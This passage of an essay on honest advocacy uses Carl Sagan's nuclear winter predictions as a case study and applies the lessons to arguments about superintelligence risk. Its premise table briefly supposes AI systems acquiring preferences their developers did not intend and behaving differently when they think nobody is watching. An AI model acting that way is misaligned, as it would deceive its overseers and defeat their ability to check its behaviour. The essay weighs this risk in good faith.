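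The failed prediction about Kuwait was modest evidence against nuclear winter and much stronger evidence against Sagan's judgment of how far to extend the theory. It counted against a premise the theory needs, that smoke from large fires rises into the stratosphere. But hundreds of separate oil wells don't heat the air as a burning city would, so the prediction could fail for Kuwait and still hold for a city like Moscow.

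In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues returned to the subject with a modern climate model. They found that a war putting 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8 °C, and that much of the cooling would last for a decade. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* compares this "single-digit" fall with the −25 °C of 1983, as if the predicted cooling had shrunk to a third of its original size. But the new figure is an average that includes the oceans, while the old one was a temperature in the middle of a continent. In Robock's model, parts of North America also cooled by more than 20 °C.

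In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. But in 2018 a team at Los Alamos had simulated the fires in a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot never rose high enough to have much effect on the climate. The main disagreement is still about how much smoke would rise that high.

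The most important conclusion was that a nuclear war could starve people in countries that no bomb had touched. That could be true at half the predicted cooling or less, and it didn't depend on sub-zero summers, extinction or a 100-megaton threshold. By emphasizing the most extreme results, Sagan let critics refute those and claim to have refuted everything. His proposed limit of 1,000 weapons was more vulnerable to criticism because it did depend on where the threshold lay.

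It is hard to say how much harm this did in practice. Johns Hopkins APL (2024), a research laboratory, reports that the science largely died down after the Cold War and that government interest has stayed low even since the studies of India and Pakistan. Damaged credibility may be part of the reason, but the end of the Cold War would have reduced interest anyway. The alarm also did some good. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the warnings about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. So nobody can show that Sagan would have achieved more by being more restrained. But he could have given Gorbachev much the same warning without the numbers that Seitz found so easy to attack.

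### Choosing arguments for an audience

An advocate speaking to generals will choose different arguments from one speaking to artists. This isn't dishonest if the advocate believes all of the arguments. A doctor may truthfully tell one patient that smoking causes cancer and another that it is ruining his tennis.

It is dishonest to offer a reason you don't believe as if you did. If an advocate who thinks copyright law should be abolished tells novelists that AI must stop because it violates copyright, the novelists are relying on a judgment the advocate never made. Even if the advocate is right that AI should stop, they have manipulated the novelists, who will be right not to trust them next time.

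A conditional argument is honest as long as the speaker states the condition. Someone who thinks Newport is wrong about superintelligence can still say, "I don't agree with you about what these companies can build, but on your own view they are doing harm." Leaving out the first half would give the false impression that the speaker shares Newport's view.

Soares worries most about a subtler case, in which the advocate gives a reason that is true and that they believe, but that isn't why they are speaking up. He gives the example of someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger and tells an official that we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. The official will reasonably assume that this is the speaker's main concern, and may write a law that deals with biological weapons and does nothing about superintelligence. Soares adds that if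 the speaker comes back a year later to say that everyone is about to die, they will already have lost their credibility.

He goes a little too far if this means that every conversation has to begin with extinction. An advocate invited to advise on biological weapons can do just that. A reasonable test is whether the listener would feel deceived on reading what the advocate tells everyone else. An official at a meeting about laboratory safety probably wouldn't feel deceived, but one who asked what the advocate feared most and heard only about laboratories probably would.

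### Saying which premises the case needs

One practical way to keep confidence, evidence and presentation together is for advocates to mark which premises their case needs and say what would change their minds. For someone who accepts the book's thesis, the result might look like this:

| Premise | If it is false | What would change the advocate's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Present training methods don't give AI the preferences its developers intend | The main argument fails | Researchers repeatedly predict what new systems will want, and are right even when the systems think nobody is watching |
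| Lessons from weaker AI won't carry over to superintelligence | Near-certainty fails, but a serious risk may remain | Safety methods keep working, unchanged, through several large jumps in ability |
| Evolution is a good analogy for training | The case loses an illustration and some support | A better account of how training shapes preferences |

A skeptic could learn more from these three rows than from a promise that the case will survive any objection. They could skip the argument about evolution and go straight to the first row. Shlegeris and Collier could point to the second row and explain why they accept the danger but doubt that catastrophe is certain.

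The practice would have worked fairly well for nuclear winter. In 1983 Sagan could have said that the danger to the world's food supply depended on large amounts of smoke reaching the stratosphere and staying there, not on temperatures falling to −25 °C, and that the limit of 1,000 weapons depended on an uncertain threshold. The milder results of 1986 would then have weakened the case for the limit and the talk of extinction, but not the warning about famine. He could also have said in advance how much a failed prediction about the Kuwait oil fires would count against him, which might have made him more hesitant to make one.

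An advocate can get around this practice by marking only the safest premises as necessary, or by naming a test that nobody can run until it is too late. The second row comes close to naming such a test, because no amount of success with weaker systems would completely rule out a failure with the first superintelligence. Advocates who believe the thesis should admit this, since it means their confidence will fall slowly whatever happens. Nobody seems to have tested how audiences react to this sort of marking. In the experiments on stated uncertainty, a precise range damaged trust less than a vague disclaimer, which gives some hope that audiences would respond well.
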